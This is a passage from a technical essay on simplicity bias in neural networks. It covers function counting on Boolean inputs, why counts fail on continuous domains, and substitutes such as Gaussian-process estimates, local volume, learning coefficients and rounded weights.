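The entropy result also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the negation of every input is also an input. A threshold unit with no bias term then gives 1 on one member of each pair and 0 on the other, so exactly half of its outputs are 1s whatever its weights. The preference for low entropy disappears, though the unit still favours functions with low LZ complexity among those it can compute. Adding ReLU layers quickly restores the preference for low entropy.

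A preference for low-entropy truth tables, those with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s, explains part of simplicity bias but not all of it. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network only on targets with exactly as many 1s as 0s. The error still varied considerably from one target to another, and it still tended to rise with LZ complexity.

### Flipping the input bits

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a different kind of simplicity for ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights and very wide layers. Their result concerns the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Starting from any n-bit input, the distance to the nearest string with a different output is, on average and for large n, at least

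√(n / (2π ln n)).

They also considered flipping bits in random order until the output changes. The average number of flips grows in proportion to n. A rough argument gives at least n/4, and simulations of networks with two hidden layers gave about n/3. By contrast, for a function picked uniformly from all Boolean functions, the nearest string with a different output is usually one flip away, and random flipping changes the output after two flips on average.

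This is because a single bit has little effect on a wide random network. Before the threshold, the output is a real number, and flipping one bit typically changes it by at most about 2/√n of its usual size. Random flips push it up and down, so their effects partly cancel. After h flips the total change is about 2√(h/n) of the usual size, which is enough to reverse the sign when h is around n/4. Picking the most damaging bit each time increases the effect of each flip by a factor of about √(2 ln n) and makes all the changes go in the same direction, so about √(n / (8 ln n)) flips are enough. This is close to the exact result, although the argument treats the effects of different flips as independent.

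For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the formula puts the nearest image that the network classifies differently about 4.3 pixel flips away, while flipping pixels at random takes roughly 260 flips to change the classification. So these networks are robust to random noise but not to a few well-chosen changes. As n grows, the distance to the nearest differently classified string shrinks as a share of n.

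The theorem describes long strings. For seven bits the formula gives 0.76, which is less than one flip, so it rules nothing out. The simulations matched the formula from about 100 bits upwards, but at 50 bits, 45% of the random strings tested still had a neighbour one flip away with a different output. The theorem and the seven-bit count support each other only loosely, since they cover different input lengths and measure different things.

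De Palma and colleagues prove that random networks are biased towards simple functions, where simple means insensitive to changes in the input. They present this as settling the conjecture of a simplicity bias, but it does not establish that probability falls exponentially with Kolmogorov or LZ complexity. They use parity to show the difference. A short program can compute parity, but flipping any input bit changes its output, so their result implies that random networks compute it with a probability exponentially small in n.

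Training can preserve or remove this insensitivity. If a network is trained to return the last bit of its input, every input is one flip away from a string with a different output. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using images of 784 black-or-white pixels. After training, the average distance from a random string to the nearest string with a different output was still close to 4.3 flips. For test images, it was about 10.5 when the network classified the image correctly and 2.3 when it did not.

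De Palma and colleagues' proof uses strings of −1s and 1s, which all lie on a sphere, and depends only on the distances between inputs. They note that it may therefore extend to every point on the sphere, with squared Euclidean distance replacing the number of flips, whereas there is no such obvious way to extend a count of functions.

### A network that is also a formula

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) makes the link between weights and complexity exact. It uses a network with one hidden layer in which each weight setting corresponds to a logical formula. The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means that it consists of clauses joined by OR, and each clause joins inputs or their negations by AND. For example, XOR is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁).

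Each hidden unit in the network is one clause. A weight of 1 puts an input into the clause, −1 puts in its negation, and 0 leaves it out. The output unit joins the clauses by OR, and a final switch can negate the result. The length of the formula, counted in inputs and negated inputs, is the number of non-zero weights in the first layer. A function's DNF complexity is the length of its shortest formula, so it equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights with which the network can compute the function. For example, XOR has a DNF complexity of four.

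Mingard's thesis, which includes the study, reports that 100 million random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions on four-bit inputs. The constant functions were the most common, and complex functions tended to be rare. However, parity functions were much rarer than other functions of the same DNF complexity.

Some very short formulas are extremely improbable under this prior, which Mingard and colleagues describe as strongly biased towards short formulas. With seven inputs, a network needs 64 hidden units to guarantee that it can compute every function. Such a network copies x₁, a formula of length one, only if every non-empty clause contains x₁ or, when the final switch is on, every one contains its negation. A random clause meets this condition about one time in three, so the probability that all 64 do is at most about 3 × 10^−31. A function that outputs 1 on just one string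 has a formula of length seven, yet it is far more probable, because 64 random clauses joined by OR cover nearly every input and the output is therefore almost always constant or close to it. The prior for this network favours lopsided tables much more than short formulas.

A network can still learn a function with a low prior if the other functions that fit the training examples have even lower priors. The study trained networks with seven-bit inputs by random sampling, since SGD cannot directly adjust weights that take only three values. The targets included the parity of the first k bits, and the training sets had up to 96 of the 128 strings. Without weight decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to four bits. With six or seven bits, its accuracy on unseen strings never rose above chance, and for seven bits it got worse as the training set grew. A likely reason is that every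 neighbour of an unseen string has the opposite label under seven-bit parity, so a learner that tends to give neighbours the same label is wrong more often as it sees more of them.

Weight decay, which here penalises long formulas directly, improved the results for parities of up to four bits. With it, the network learned to copy a single bit perfectly from 64 examples, even though that rule is rare under its prior. The network also found the exact eight-clause formula for four-bit parity. Weight decay did not help with six or seven bits, where even the shortest formulas have 192 and 448 terms respectively.

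## Why the count needs a finite domain

The counting experiments all used finite sets of bit strings, but many quantities a network might take as input, such as temperatures or distances, vary continuously. In an appendix, Yang and Salman asked which of their findings for Boolean inputs also hold for points on a sphere, Gaussian inputs and real images. Two of the findings concerned training, and they could repeat those experiments on the sphere and the Gaussian. They could not do this with the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues had measured, which, they wrote, "depends on the finiteness of the boolean cube as a domain". The Boolean cube is the set of all n-bit strings, pictured as the corners of an n-dimensional cube.

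Yang and Salman conclude only that they cannot effectively test for the simplicity bias on a sphere, not that the bias disappears there.

### What goes wrong on a sphere

A count estimates P(f) from how often f comes up, so at least some functions have to come up more than once. This happens on seven-bit strings because the network's outputs have gaps between them. Before the final threshold, the network assigns a real number to each of the 128 strings. The output bias, a constant added at the last step, shifts all these numbers equally. The function changes only when one of them crosses zero, so an interval of output biases gives the same function, and that interval has positive probability.

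On a sphere, each non-constant function has probability zero. The network's output before the threshold varies continuously over the sphere, which is connected. If the function is not constant, this output is above zero at some points and not at others, so it takes every value in between, and even a tiny change in the output bias pushes some points across zero. With all the other weights fixed, at most one value of the output bias therefore gives that function, and a continuous random variable has probability zero of taking any single value. The same argument works for any network with continuous activation functions and a continuously distributed output bias, on any connected domain, including the whole input space when the inputs are Gaussian.

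In a sample of a million networks, every non-constant function would then appear exactly once and get an estimated probability of one in a million. In a sample of a billion, each estimate would be one in a billion, so the estimates would never settle on a value as the sample grew.

Complexity is also harder to measure on a sphere. LZ complexity needs a finite string of outputs, which a function on a sphere does not have. Kolmogorov complexity does not help if the description has to be exact. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many flat cuts that halve a sphere, so almost none of these cuts has a finite description. By this standard, a flat cut in a typical direction is as complex as a wildly irregular pattern.

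The third problem is that the entropy of the prior can be infinite. This entropy is the average of −log₂ P(f), or roughly the number of bits needed to record which function a random draw produced. (It is different from the entropy of a single function's outputs.) On seven-bit strings, the prior's entropy cannot exceed 128 bits. When the prior is spread over functions that each have probability zero, its entropy is infinite, and the code words in the argument from algorithmic information theory are infinitely long.

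### Half-circles

A threshold unit with two real inputs and no bias term shows how a count stops working as points are added to the domain. The domain is N evenly spaced points on a circle, where N is odd. The unit's two weights define a direction, which we draw uniformly at random, and the unit outputs 1 for the points on the half of the circle centred on that direction.

As the direction turns through a full circle, each point enters the half-circle once and leaves it once, so the labelling changes 2N times. Because N is odd, no two points are opposite each other, so the changes happen one at a time, at equal intervals. The unit therefore produces 2N different labellings, each with probability 1/(2N). With seven points, the 14 labellings are the seven runs of three neighbouring 1s and the seven runs of four.

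A learner that guessed uniformly would give each of the 2^N possible labellings a probability of 2^−N. The unit gives each labelling it can produce a probability 2^N/(2N) times as high.

| Points | Labellings the unit produces | Probability of each | Probability under uniform guessing | Ratio | Entropy of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 1/14 | 1/128 | 9.1 | 3.8 bits |
| 101 | 202 | 1/202 | 4 × 10^−31 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 7.7 bits |
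| 1001 | 2002 | 1/2002 | 5 × 10^−302 | 1.1 × 10^298 | 11.0 bits |

As N grows, the probability of each labelling falls to zero. The entropy of the prior rises without limit, though far more slowly than the entropy of uniform guessing, which is N bits. Meanwhile, the ratio grows enormously, so the bias becomes stronger relative to uniform guessing.

A count would show only the absolute probabilities. With 101 points, 10,000 random draws would produce each labelling about 50 times. With a billion and one points, the same number of draws would have about a 97.5% chance of producing no labelling twice. The plot of frequency against rank would then be flat, as it would be for a network with no bias, even though the unit and its distribution of weights had not changed.

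The ratio has no meaning on the full circle because there is no usable uniform distribution over all functions to compare with. Drawing a function uniformly would mean flipping a separate coin for every point, and the set of points assigned 1 would almost never have a measurable area.

### Functions that keep a positive probability

Constant functions are an exception. A network's output before the threshold can stay well away from zero over the whole domain, and then small changes in the weights do not change the function.

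A ReLU network with one hidden layer of H units can do this even on an unbounded domain. Before the threshold it computes

v₁ ReLU(h₁(x)) + … + v_H ReLU(h_H(x)) + c,

where hᵢ(x) is the weighted sum entering hidden unit i, vᵢ is that unit's output weight and c is the output bias. A ReLU never gives a negative number. If all the output weights and the output bias are positive, the total is at least c, so the network outputs 1 for every possible x. When each of these H + 1 numbers is independently positive with probability 1/2, this happens with probability 2^−(H+1), or about 5 × 10^−13 for 40 hidden units. By the same reasoning, constant 0 has at least this probability. Both figures are only lower bounds, since many other weight settings also give a constant output.

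On a bounded domain, constants can be common. Suppose the threshold unit on a circle of radius 1 also has a bias term b. Its weighted sum varies between −|w| and |w| around the circle, where |w| is the length of the weight vector, so the output is constant exactly when b is larger in size than |w|. If the two weights are standard Gaussians and b is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probability of a constant output is

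1 − 1/√(1 + σ²).

For σ = 1, the two constant functions have a combined probability of about 29%, split equally between constant 0 and constant 1. The remaining 71% is spread over uncountably many arcs, each with probability zero. As σ grows, the probability of each constant approaches one half, the same limit that Mingard and colleagues found for seven-bit inputs.

A count on this circle would therefore find two very common functions, the constants, and no other repeats. Constants are the simplest functions, so this is a real simplicity bias, but the count doesn't show which of the other functions the unit is more likely to produce. Mingard and colleagues' theorem about extra ReLU layers and lopsided outputs goes a little further, since it holds for any finite set of points, however densely they cover a sphere. On the sphere, the share of 1s also has a natural meaning, as the share of the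 surface where the network outputs 1.

Some non-constant functions can have positive probability too. If a ReLU network has no bias terms and its only input is one real number, multiplying that input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The sign of the output therefore depends only on whether the input is positive or negative. Ignoring the input zero, the sign can be only one of four functions on the whole real line, so a count would work. Counting fails when there are uncountably many functions, which is usual but not guaranteed on an uncountable domain.

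### Finite domains that are too large

Yang and Salman include the image collections CIFAR10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) among the distributions with uncountable support. This is a reasonable idealisation, but there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each, which allows 256^784, or about 10^1888, images. Even the points on a sphere are finite in number once a computer has rounded their coordinates. In principle, one could count functions on any of these domains.

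In practice, nobody can write down even one such function, since the table for a yes-or-no rule on MNIST-sized images has 10^1888 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues said that counting is easiest when the functions form a discrete set and when that set is small enough for some of them to appear more than once. Functions on images meet only the first condition. The same is true of functions on the 128-bit strings in Yang and Salman's own training experiments, where the table for one function would have about 3 × 10^38 entries.

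The difficulty starts with much shorter strings. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so recording the functions of ten billion random networks would take about 10^16 output bits. The threshold unit with no bias term would still produce constant 0 about 9,500 times in such a sample, because that function's prior is exactly 2^−20. Most other functions would never appear. If Zipf's law held for 20 bits as it does for seven, only about 14,000 functions would have an expected count of one or more, and together they would account for about one draw in 72,000, compared with about one in five for seven bits.

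Restricting the weights does not solve this. Pakman and colleagues studied image classifiers whose weights could only be −1 or +1, and their smallest network had 75,958 weights. Since they could not check all 2^75,958 settings, they grouped the networks by accuracy on the training and test images and estimated the size of each group. These estimates show how many of the networks that fit the training data also predict well, but not which functions they compute. Another option is to count labellings of a short list of images.

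### What happens to distances

Critics of the Boolean experiments have raised a more basic objection, which would apply even with unlimited computing power. Treating all functions as equally likely is a natural baseline if the inputs are unrelated labels. But points in space have distances between them, and almost any sensible rule treats close points alike. Such rules are a tiny fraction of all functions, so any method that uses distance will look strongly biased towards simplicity compared with this baseline.

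In the circle example, suppose a program picks two of the 101 gaps between neighbouring points at random, then flips a coin to decide which of the two resulting arcs gets the 1s. It has 10,100 possible outputs, each about 3 × 10^26 times as probable as under uniform guessing. This program does not resemble a neural network, so a huge ratio is not evidence of anything special to networks. The same concern applies to bit strings, because each weight of a threshold unit affects every string in which its bit is 1. With seven-bit inputs, each weight affects 64 of the 128 strings, and their outputs tend to change together.

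The objection continues that turning continuous inputs into a finite list can discard the distances between them altogether. Plain information theory measures how many bits it takes to identify an outcome and ignores the distance between outcomes. Rate-distortion theory takes that distance into account by measuring how many bits it takes to specify an outcome approximately, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

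The critics' example is a standard Gaussian cut into a trillion pieces, which are then scattered along the number line. In plain information theory, the original and the scattered version are equally complex. But reporting a value to within about 0.1 takes only a little over three bits for the original. If the scattered pieces are equally probable and far apart, it takes about 40 bits, because one has to say which piece the value is in.

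Shuffling the positions of 101 points in some fixed, arbitrary way turns the 202 half-circle labellings into 202 shuffled labellings. Each still has probability 1/202, so the prior's entropy and frequency plot do not change. But the 1s no longer form a single run, and a learner with the shuffled prior would do badly at predicting half-circles. Distinguishing the two priors therefore takes a measure that uses the arrangement of the points, which a count of functions does not.

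One of the researchers behind the Boolean experiments has replied that discrete complexity measures are proxies and are not supposed to capture everything that matters about a network. Different measures usually give most objects roughly similar relative complexities, so a pattern that shows up under several of them will probably also hold for the ideal measure, whatever that is. He also pointed out that estimating probabilities by sampling requires sorting functions into a finite number of groups, and invited suggestions for avoiding this. In a comment on *parsing chris mingard on neural networks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, the writer of the article under discussion agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here and explains that it appears only because the theoretical bound uses it.

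The critics answer that measures may agree about a set of objects and still disagree once those objects are translated into another form. This seems right. Half-circles can be translated well, by labelling in order around the circle, or badly, by shuffling the labels, and agreement between several measures of Boolean strings cannot show which kind of translation was used. The reply they are answering shows that sampling needs some grouping of functions, but not that any particular grouping keeps what matters.

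The objection is weaker against the seven-bit experiment. Bit strings have a natural distance, the Hamming distance, and the two sensitivity measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues used depend on it. Because the strings are listed in numerical order, LZ complexity also partly reflects how they are arranged. The experiment therefore took distance into account, although its uniform baseline did not.

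A preference for giving nearby points the same output is also not enough to explain good predictions when the inputs have many dimensions. Valle Pérez and colleagues make a rough estimate for a learner with only this preference, counting points as nearby if they are closer than some length λ. A d-dimensional domain of volume 1 contains about (1/λ)^d cells of width λ. The learner can choose each cell's output freely, so it has about 2^((1/λ)^d) equally likely functions. If each cell is half as wide as the domain, there are 4 cells in two dimensions but about 10^236 in 784. Almost none of the 10^236 cells would contain a training example, and the learner could only guess in the others. A network that predicts well on images must have a stronger bias than this. A learner that only prefers nearby points to have the same output would therefore be a more informative baseline than uniform guessing,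 but the Boolean count does not compare networks with it.

The choice of measure also matters because, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out, any predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, and so has a simplicity bias by that standard. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore has content only if we choose the measure independently of the network. Numerical order and LZ complexity provide such a measure for bit strings. No equally standard measure exists for functions on a high-dimensional sphere, whose points have no natural order.

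### Zero probability without the loss of bias

The prior still exists on an uncountable domain and assigns probabilities to sets of functions, much as a continuous distribution of heights gives a positive probability to the range from 179 to 181 centimetres and zero to any exact height. Pakman and colleagues call simplicity bias "a well-defined property of the learning setup" because the set-up determines a probability distribution over functions, which can exist without any single function having positive probability.

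For half-circles, one useful set contains all the rules that disagree with a given rule on at most 1% of the circle. Turning the direction by some angle changes the output on two arcs of that angle, so the set contains the directions within 1.8 degrees on either side. These make up 3.6 of the 360 degrees, which gives the set a probability of exactly 1%. With 101 points, the unit has a probability of 3/202, or about 1.5%, of disagreeing with a given half-circle labelling on at most one point. For uniform guessing, the probability is 4 × 10^−29. As the points become denser, with the tolerance held at 1% of them, the unit's probability stays close to 1% while that of uniform guessing goes to zero.

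*Deep lifts* uses a tolerance in a proof about deep ReLU networks with continuous weights and continuous inputs. It considers a network of width W and depth D whose weights one draws uniformly, within fixed limits, from all those that fit n training examples to within a tolerance τ. Suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, reproduces the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network is off by more than τ is at most about

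wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. Doubling W doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

The proof relies on there being many ways to build the small network into the large one. Earlier proofs allowed each weight only a limited set of values, so they could fix some weights exactly and still have many settings left. With continuous weights, fixing even one exactly leaves a set of probability zero. The new proof instead lets every weight vary within a small range and shows that the output stays within the tolerance. The bound has an extra factor d because small changes can grow as they pass through the layers.

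Here a function is simple if a small network can approximate it, which differs from having low LZ complexity. The theorem therefore does not extend the seven-bit result to continuous inputs, but it shows that weights can favour simple functions strongly enough to guarantee good predictions, even when every exact function that fits the data may have probability zero.

The absence of repeats on a sphere is therefore not evidence for or against a simplicity bias there. Researchers have to measure something other than how often each exact function appears. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes two ways to do this, Fourier analysis of a network's outputs on evenly spaced inputs and measuring how much the output varies along a path from one input to another. Either can be used to score a single network, so neither requires two networks in the sample to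 compute the same function.

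## Substitutes for counting on continuous inputs

There are three main ways to get non-zero probabilities on a continuous domain. One can record a network's outputs only on a fixed list of inputs, group all networks that behave almost like a given one, or round the weights so that only finitely many networks exist.

### Labelling a fixed list of images

A two-class network can label ten images in only 2^10, or 1,024, ways, however many other images exist. Valle Pérez and colleagues picked ten MNIST images and randomly sampled the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 784 ReLUs ten million times. That is nearly 10,000 samples per labelling on average, so counting gives good estimates of the common labellings' probabilities.

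Counting fails again on longer lists, because a thousand images have 2^1000 labellings, or about 10^301, and a sample would rarely contain the same one twice. For such lists, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the probabilities from a Gaussian process, which a random network becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide.

Before the final threshold, the output at one input is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. Such a sum is close to Gaussian when the layer is wide. The outputs at several inputs are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances determine everything else about them. The covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′ is the conjugate kernel, k(x, x′), which depends on the architecture and on the variances of the weights and bias terms. For m inputs, these values form an m × m matrix K, and the list of outputs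 y has a probability density proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y).

The probability of a labelling is the probability that every output has the right sign. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that they get the same label is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For two inputs at right angles, the kernel of a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer and no bias terms gives a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, so the two inputs get the same label with probability 60%. A second hidden layer raises the correlation to 0.49 and the probability to 66%.

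Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this approximation on the ten MNIST images by drawing labellings from both the Gaussian process and the network. The two sets of frequencies agreed very closely, although a width of 784 units is far from infinite. Their plot shows only labellings that appeared in both samples, so it does not cover the rarest ones.

The probability of a given set of signs on a thousand images has no simple formula. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by expectation propagation, which starts from a rough Gaussian approximation and corrects it one label at a time. A cruder method gave log-probabilities within about 10% of those from expectation propagation. A 10% difference in log-probability can be a large difference in probability. For example, if one method gives 10^−200, the other could give 10^−180. Valle Pérez and colleagues also noticed that expectation propagation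 seemed to overestimate probabilities.

They used this tool to study a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 random CIFAR10 images. They drew the weights 250 times, recorded the labelling each time and estimated its probability. To measure complexity, they used the critical sample ratio (CSR), the share of these images that have a point within a small fixed distance where the network gives a different output. A low CSR means that few of the images lie close to a boundary between the two classes. Unlike LZ complexity, the CSR does not require ordering the images.

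Lower CSR correlated strongly with higher probability among the labellings. This is the closest counterpart on real images to the seven-bit result, but it is weaker evidence. Random weights readily produce all 250 labellings, so the plot is unlikely to include a simple but rare one. Lopsided labellings may also explain part of the correlation, since a network that gives nearly every image the same label tends to have few images near a boundary. Finally, the CSR depends on the network's outputs between the listed images, while the estimated probability depends only on its outputs at those images.

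Replacing true labels with random ones provides a test that does not rely on the CSR. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of several collections, merged the ten classes into two, and randomised a growing share of the labels. The estimated probability of the resulting labelling fell by many orders of magnitude as the share of random labels grew.

They also published error bounds calculated from these probabilities, so the probabilities can be recovered from the bounds. For the convolutional network, the probability of the true labelling is roughly 10^−620 for the 10,000 MNIST images and roughly 10^−2,875 for the CIFAR10 images. Uniform guessing would give either labelling a probability of about 10^−3,010.

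The CIFAR10 labelling is therefore about 10^135 times as probable as under uniform guessing. This ratio accumulates over 10,000 images, so the advantage per image is small. Predicting each label in turn, given the earlier ones, with an average probability of 52% would give the same ratio. For MNIST, the average is 87%.

The estimates also depend on the weight distribution. With a standard deviation of 10 for the weights and bias terms, a fully connected network was more likely to produce the true labelling of MNIST than that of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. With a standard deviation of 1, the Fashion-MNIST labelling was more likely.

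Another option is to count levels of complexity instead of labellings. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks and recorded the critical sample ratio (CSR) of each on 1,000 MNIST images. The CSR can take at most 1,001 values, so many networks have the same CSR even if no two produce the same labelling. When the standard deviation of the weights rose from 1 to 2, complex labellings became much more probable. This method works because a classifier has a finite set of labels. In regression, the outputs are real numbers, so even a single input allows uncountably many answers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues leave that case to future work.

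A list of images can be used to group functions by the labels they give those images, as Mingard and colleagues did with the test images in their 2020 comparison with SGD. The grouping doesn't use the correct labels. A longer list gives finer groups. If two functions disagree on 1% of all the images one might meet, the probability that they agree on every image in a random list is 90% for ten images, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. A long random list therefore separates most functions that differ noticeably on the kind of image it contains, but it doesn't measure how they differ on other kinds.

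The choice of images also affects how strong the bias appears. If a network's outputs at two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the inputs get the same label 86% of the time, compared with 50% if the correlation is zero. The same network will therefore look strongly biased towards constant labellings on a list of similar images, but much less so on a list of very different ones.

### Grouping networks within a tolerance

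Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that random weights land in a region around a trained network's weights where the network behaves almost the same. They call this probability the local volume.

Local volume is defined using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A new set of weights is counted if the KL divergence between its network and the trained one, averaged over a set of inputs, stays below a tolerance all along the straight line from the trained weights to the new ones. This region leaves out distant copies, such as the same network with its hidden units in a different order, so the local volume is smaller than the total probability of a network behaving like the trained one.

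Their main example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, they estimate its local volume at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

Taking the logarithm of that number and dividing by the number of weights gives about 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store a weight. Part of the excess may come from trained weights far out in the tails of the initial distribution, and part from the method, which tends to underestimate volumes.

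Scherlis and Belrose estimate a volume by picking random directions starting at the trained weights and searching along each for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the tolerance. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. When n is in the millions, the few directions with the largest r account for most of this average, and a sample of 100 or even 3,000 directions will almost certainly miss them.

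Suppose the region is an ellipsoid whose semi-axes have length 1 in half of the dimensions and 100 in the other half. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit r to about 1.4. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 10. With a million weights, the volume estimated by sampling is therefore too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

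Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often along directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using running averages of squared gradients, which Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already computes. The corrected method is very unlikely to overestimate a volume by much, so when two versions of it disagree, the larger estimate is better. They still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volumes.

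The volume also depends on the tolerance. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the trained weights, halving the tolerance shortens every axis by a factor of √2, so the volume is proportional to the tolerance to the power n/2. Pythia 31M roughly followed this rule. Lowering its tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 would divide the volume by about 10^15,500,000, which changes the exponent of 360 million by only 4%. The volume still depends on the test inputs, and Pythia's behaviour was measured on just 20 pieces of text.

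The power n/2 applies when every change in the weights changes the network's behaviour. Many networks have redundant weights, and singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, deals with that case. For a small tolerance ε in the loss (the error that training reduces), it gives the volume as approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. With no redundancy, λ is half the number of weights and m is 1. If a network has two weights and only one of them affects the output, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, and the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases.

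A network with two weights also shows how a tolerance can reveal a bias that exact counting misses. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is w₁w₂x, and both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Every exact function has probability zero, but the product w₁w₂ is within 0.01 of 0 with probability 5.6% and within 0.01 of 0.5 with probability 0.69%. The constant function 0 is therefore about eight times as probable as the function x/2 at this tolerance, and about 15 times as probable at a tolerance of 0.0001. This is because w₁w₂ is close to zero whenever either weight is. In the formula, both functions have λ = 1/2, but m is 2 for the constant function and 1 for x/2.

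*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length. In its setup, a sender transmits a dataset in two parts, first an approximate description of a network and then the data, encoded using that network's predictions. As in the coding argument from algorithmic information theory, more probable items get shorter code words, but here the items are groups of similar networks, not exact functions. A group that fills a share V of weight space gets a code word of length −log V.

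A tighter tolerance makes the predictions better and the code word longer. With n examples, the best tolerance is around 1/n, because n examples are too few to reveal finer differences. The message is then about λ log n longer than one from a sender who knows the true distribution of the data. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so lowering λ by 1 shortens the message by about 20 bits. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can express the true distribution exactly.

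This would be circular as evidence of a simplicity bias, because Urdshals and colleagues call a distribution simple relative to a model if it fills a large share of the model's weight space. The claim again needs support from an independently measurable property.

Urdshals and colleagues tested one such property, how coarsely one can round a network's weights. Their theory predicts that a network with d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss within ε of its original value. For checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with their estimate of λ (R² = 0.98).

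The fit is good, but it leaves out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate somewhat anyway. Urdshals and colleagues also caution that estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values.

Scherlis and Belrose looked at another independent property, performance on new images. They trained two copies of a 3.4-million-weight image classifier on CIFAR10 and "poisoned" one by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume at the end of training, but the larger one for much of it. The order switched after about 30,000 steps, around the time the poisoned network's performance on new images fell well behind.

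We would expect this if functions that generalise well take up more weight space, but the comparison covers only two networks and uses volume estimates of unknown accuracy. It also leaves the power law unsettled, since Scherlis and Belrose found a power close to n/2, while other work on the local learning coefficient finds smaller ones. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measured KL divergence instead of training loss, or because their Gaussian distribution of weights limits how much volume a redundant direction can add.

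One can also apply the tolerance to the training loss and accept any network that fits the examples closely enough. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) does this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Another such network supplies the correct answers. The paper reports drawing random weights until the training loss fell below 0.01, and repeating this 1,000 times for networks of two, four and six layers. The test losses agreed with a theoretical estimate of how many examples are enough for good generalisation. However, linear networks can compute only linear functions, so the experiment provides little evidence about a preference among more complicated functions.

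### Rounding the weights

If each of a network's M weights can take only Q values, there are at most Q^M networks and therefore at most Q^M functions, even when the inputs are points on a sphere. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove a lower bound on the probability of certain functions, whereas algorithmic information theory gives only an upper bound.

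They suppose that a small network, the teacher, computes the target function, and they draw the weights of a larger network, the student, uniformly from the Q values, which must include zero. The student computes exactly the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have no effect on the output.

Consider a student with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and no bias terms, whose weights can take four values. It has 1,100 weights. Suppose the teacher has only two hidden units. The student matches it if three things happen:

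1. The 20 weights leading into the student's first two hidden units equal the teacher's.
2. The two weights leading out of those units also equal the teacher's.
3. The weights leading out of the other 98 units are all zero.

This fixes 120 weights. The remaining 980 lead into units that don't affect the output, so they can take any values. The student therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 4^−120, or about 6 × 10^−73. The true probability is higher, since the copied units could be anywhere in the hidden layer. If the teacher has 20 hidden units instead of two, copying it fixes 300 weights and the lower bound drops to about 2 × 10^−181.

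These probabilities are tiny, but they are larger than the probability of any single setting of all 1,100 weights, which is about 10^−662. Each weight that a function leaves free multiplies the function's share of the weight space by four, so choosing weights uniformly gives a far from uniform distribution over functions.

In deeper networks the result depends on how one can switch off a unit. In a standard fully connected network, every copied unit needs a zero weight from every extra unit in the layer before it. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with ten copied units in each, this fixes 10,010 of the roughly one million weights and bias terms. Some networks also multiply the input to each unit by an adjustable scale. Setting a unit's scale and bias term to zero then switches it off for every unit in the next layer, so only 2,100 values need to be fixed. The result of Buzaglo and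 colleagues can therefore distinguish between architectures, which the bound from algorithmic information theory barely does.

The lower bound also depends on Q. In the example with two teacher units, it is 2^−240 with two-bit weights but 2^−3840 with 32-bit weights, and it approaches zero as Q grows. Rounding therefore removes the zero-probability problem only at a given precision. Even two-bit precision can be realistic, since Buzaglo and colleagues cite results in which standard image classifiers lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy with two-bit weights.

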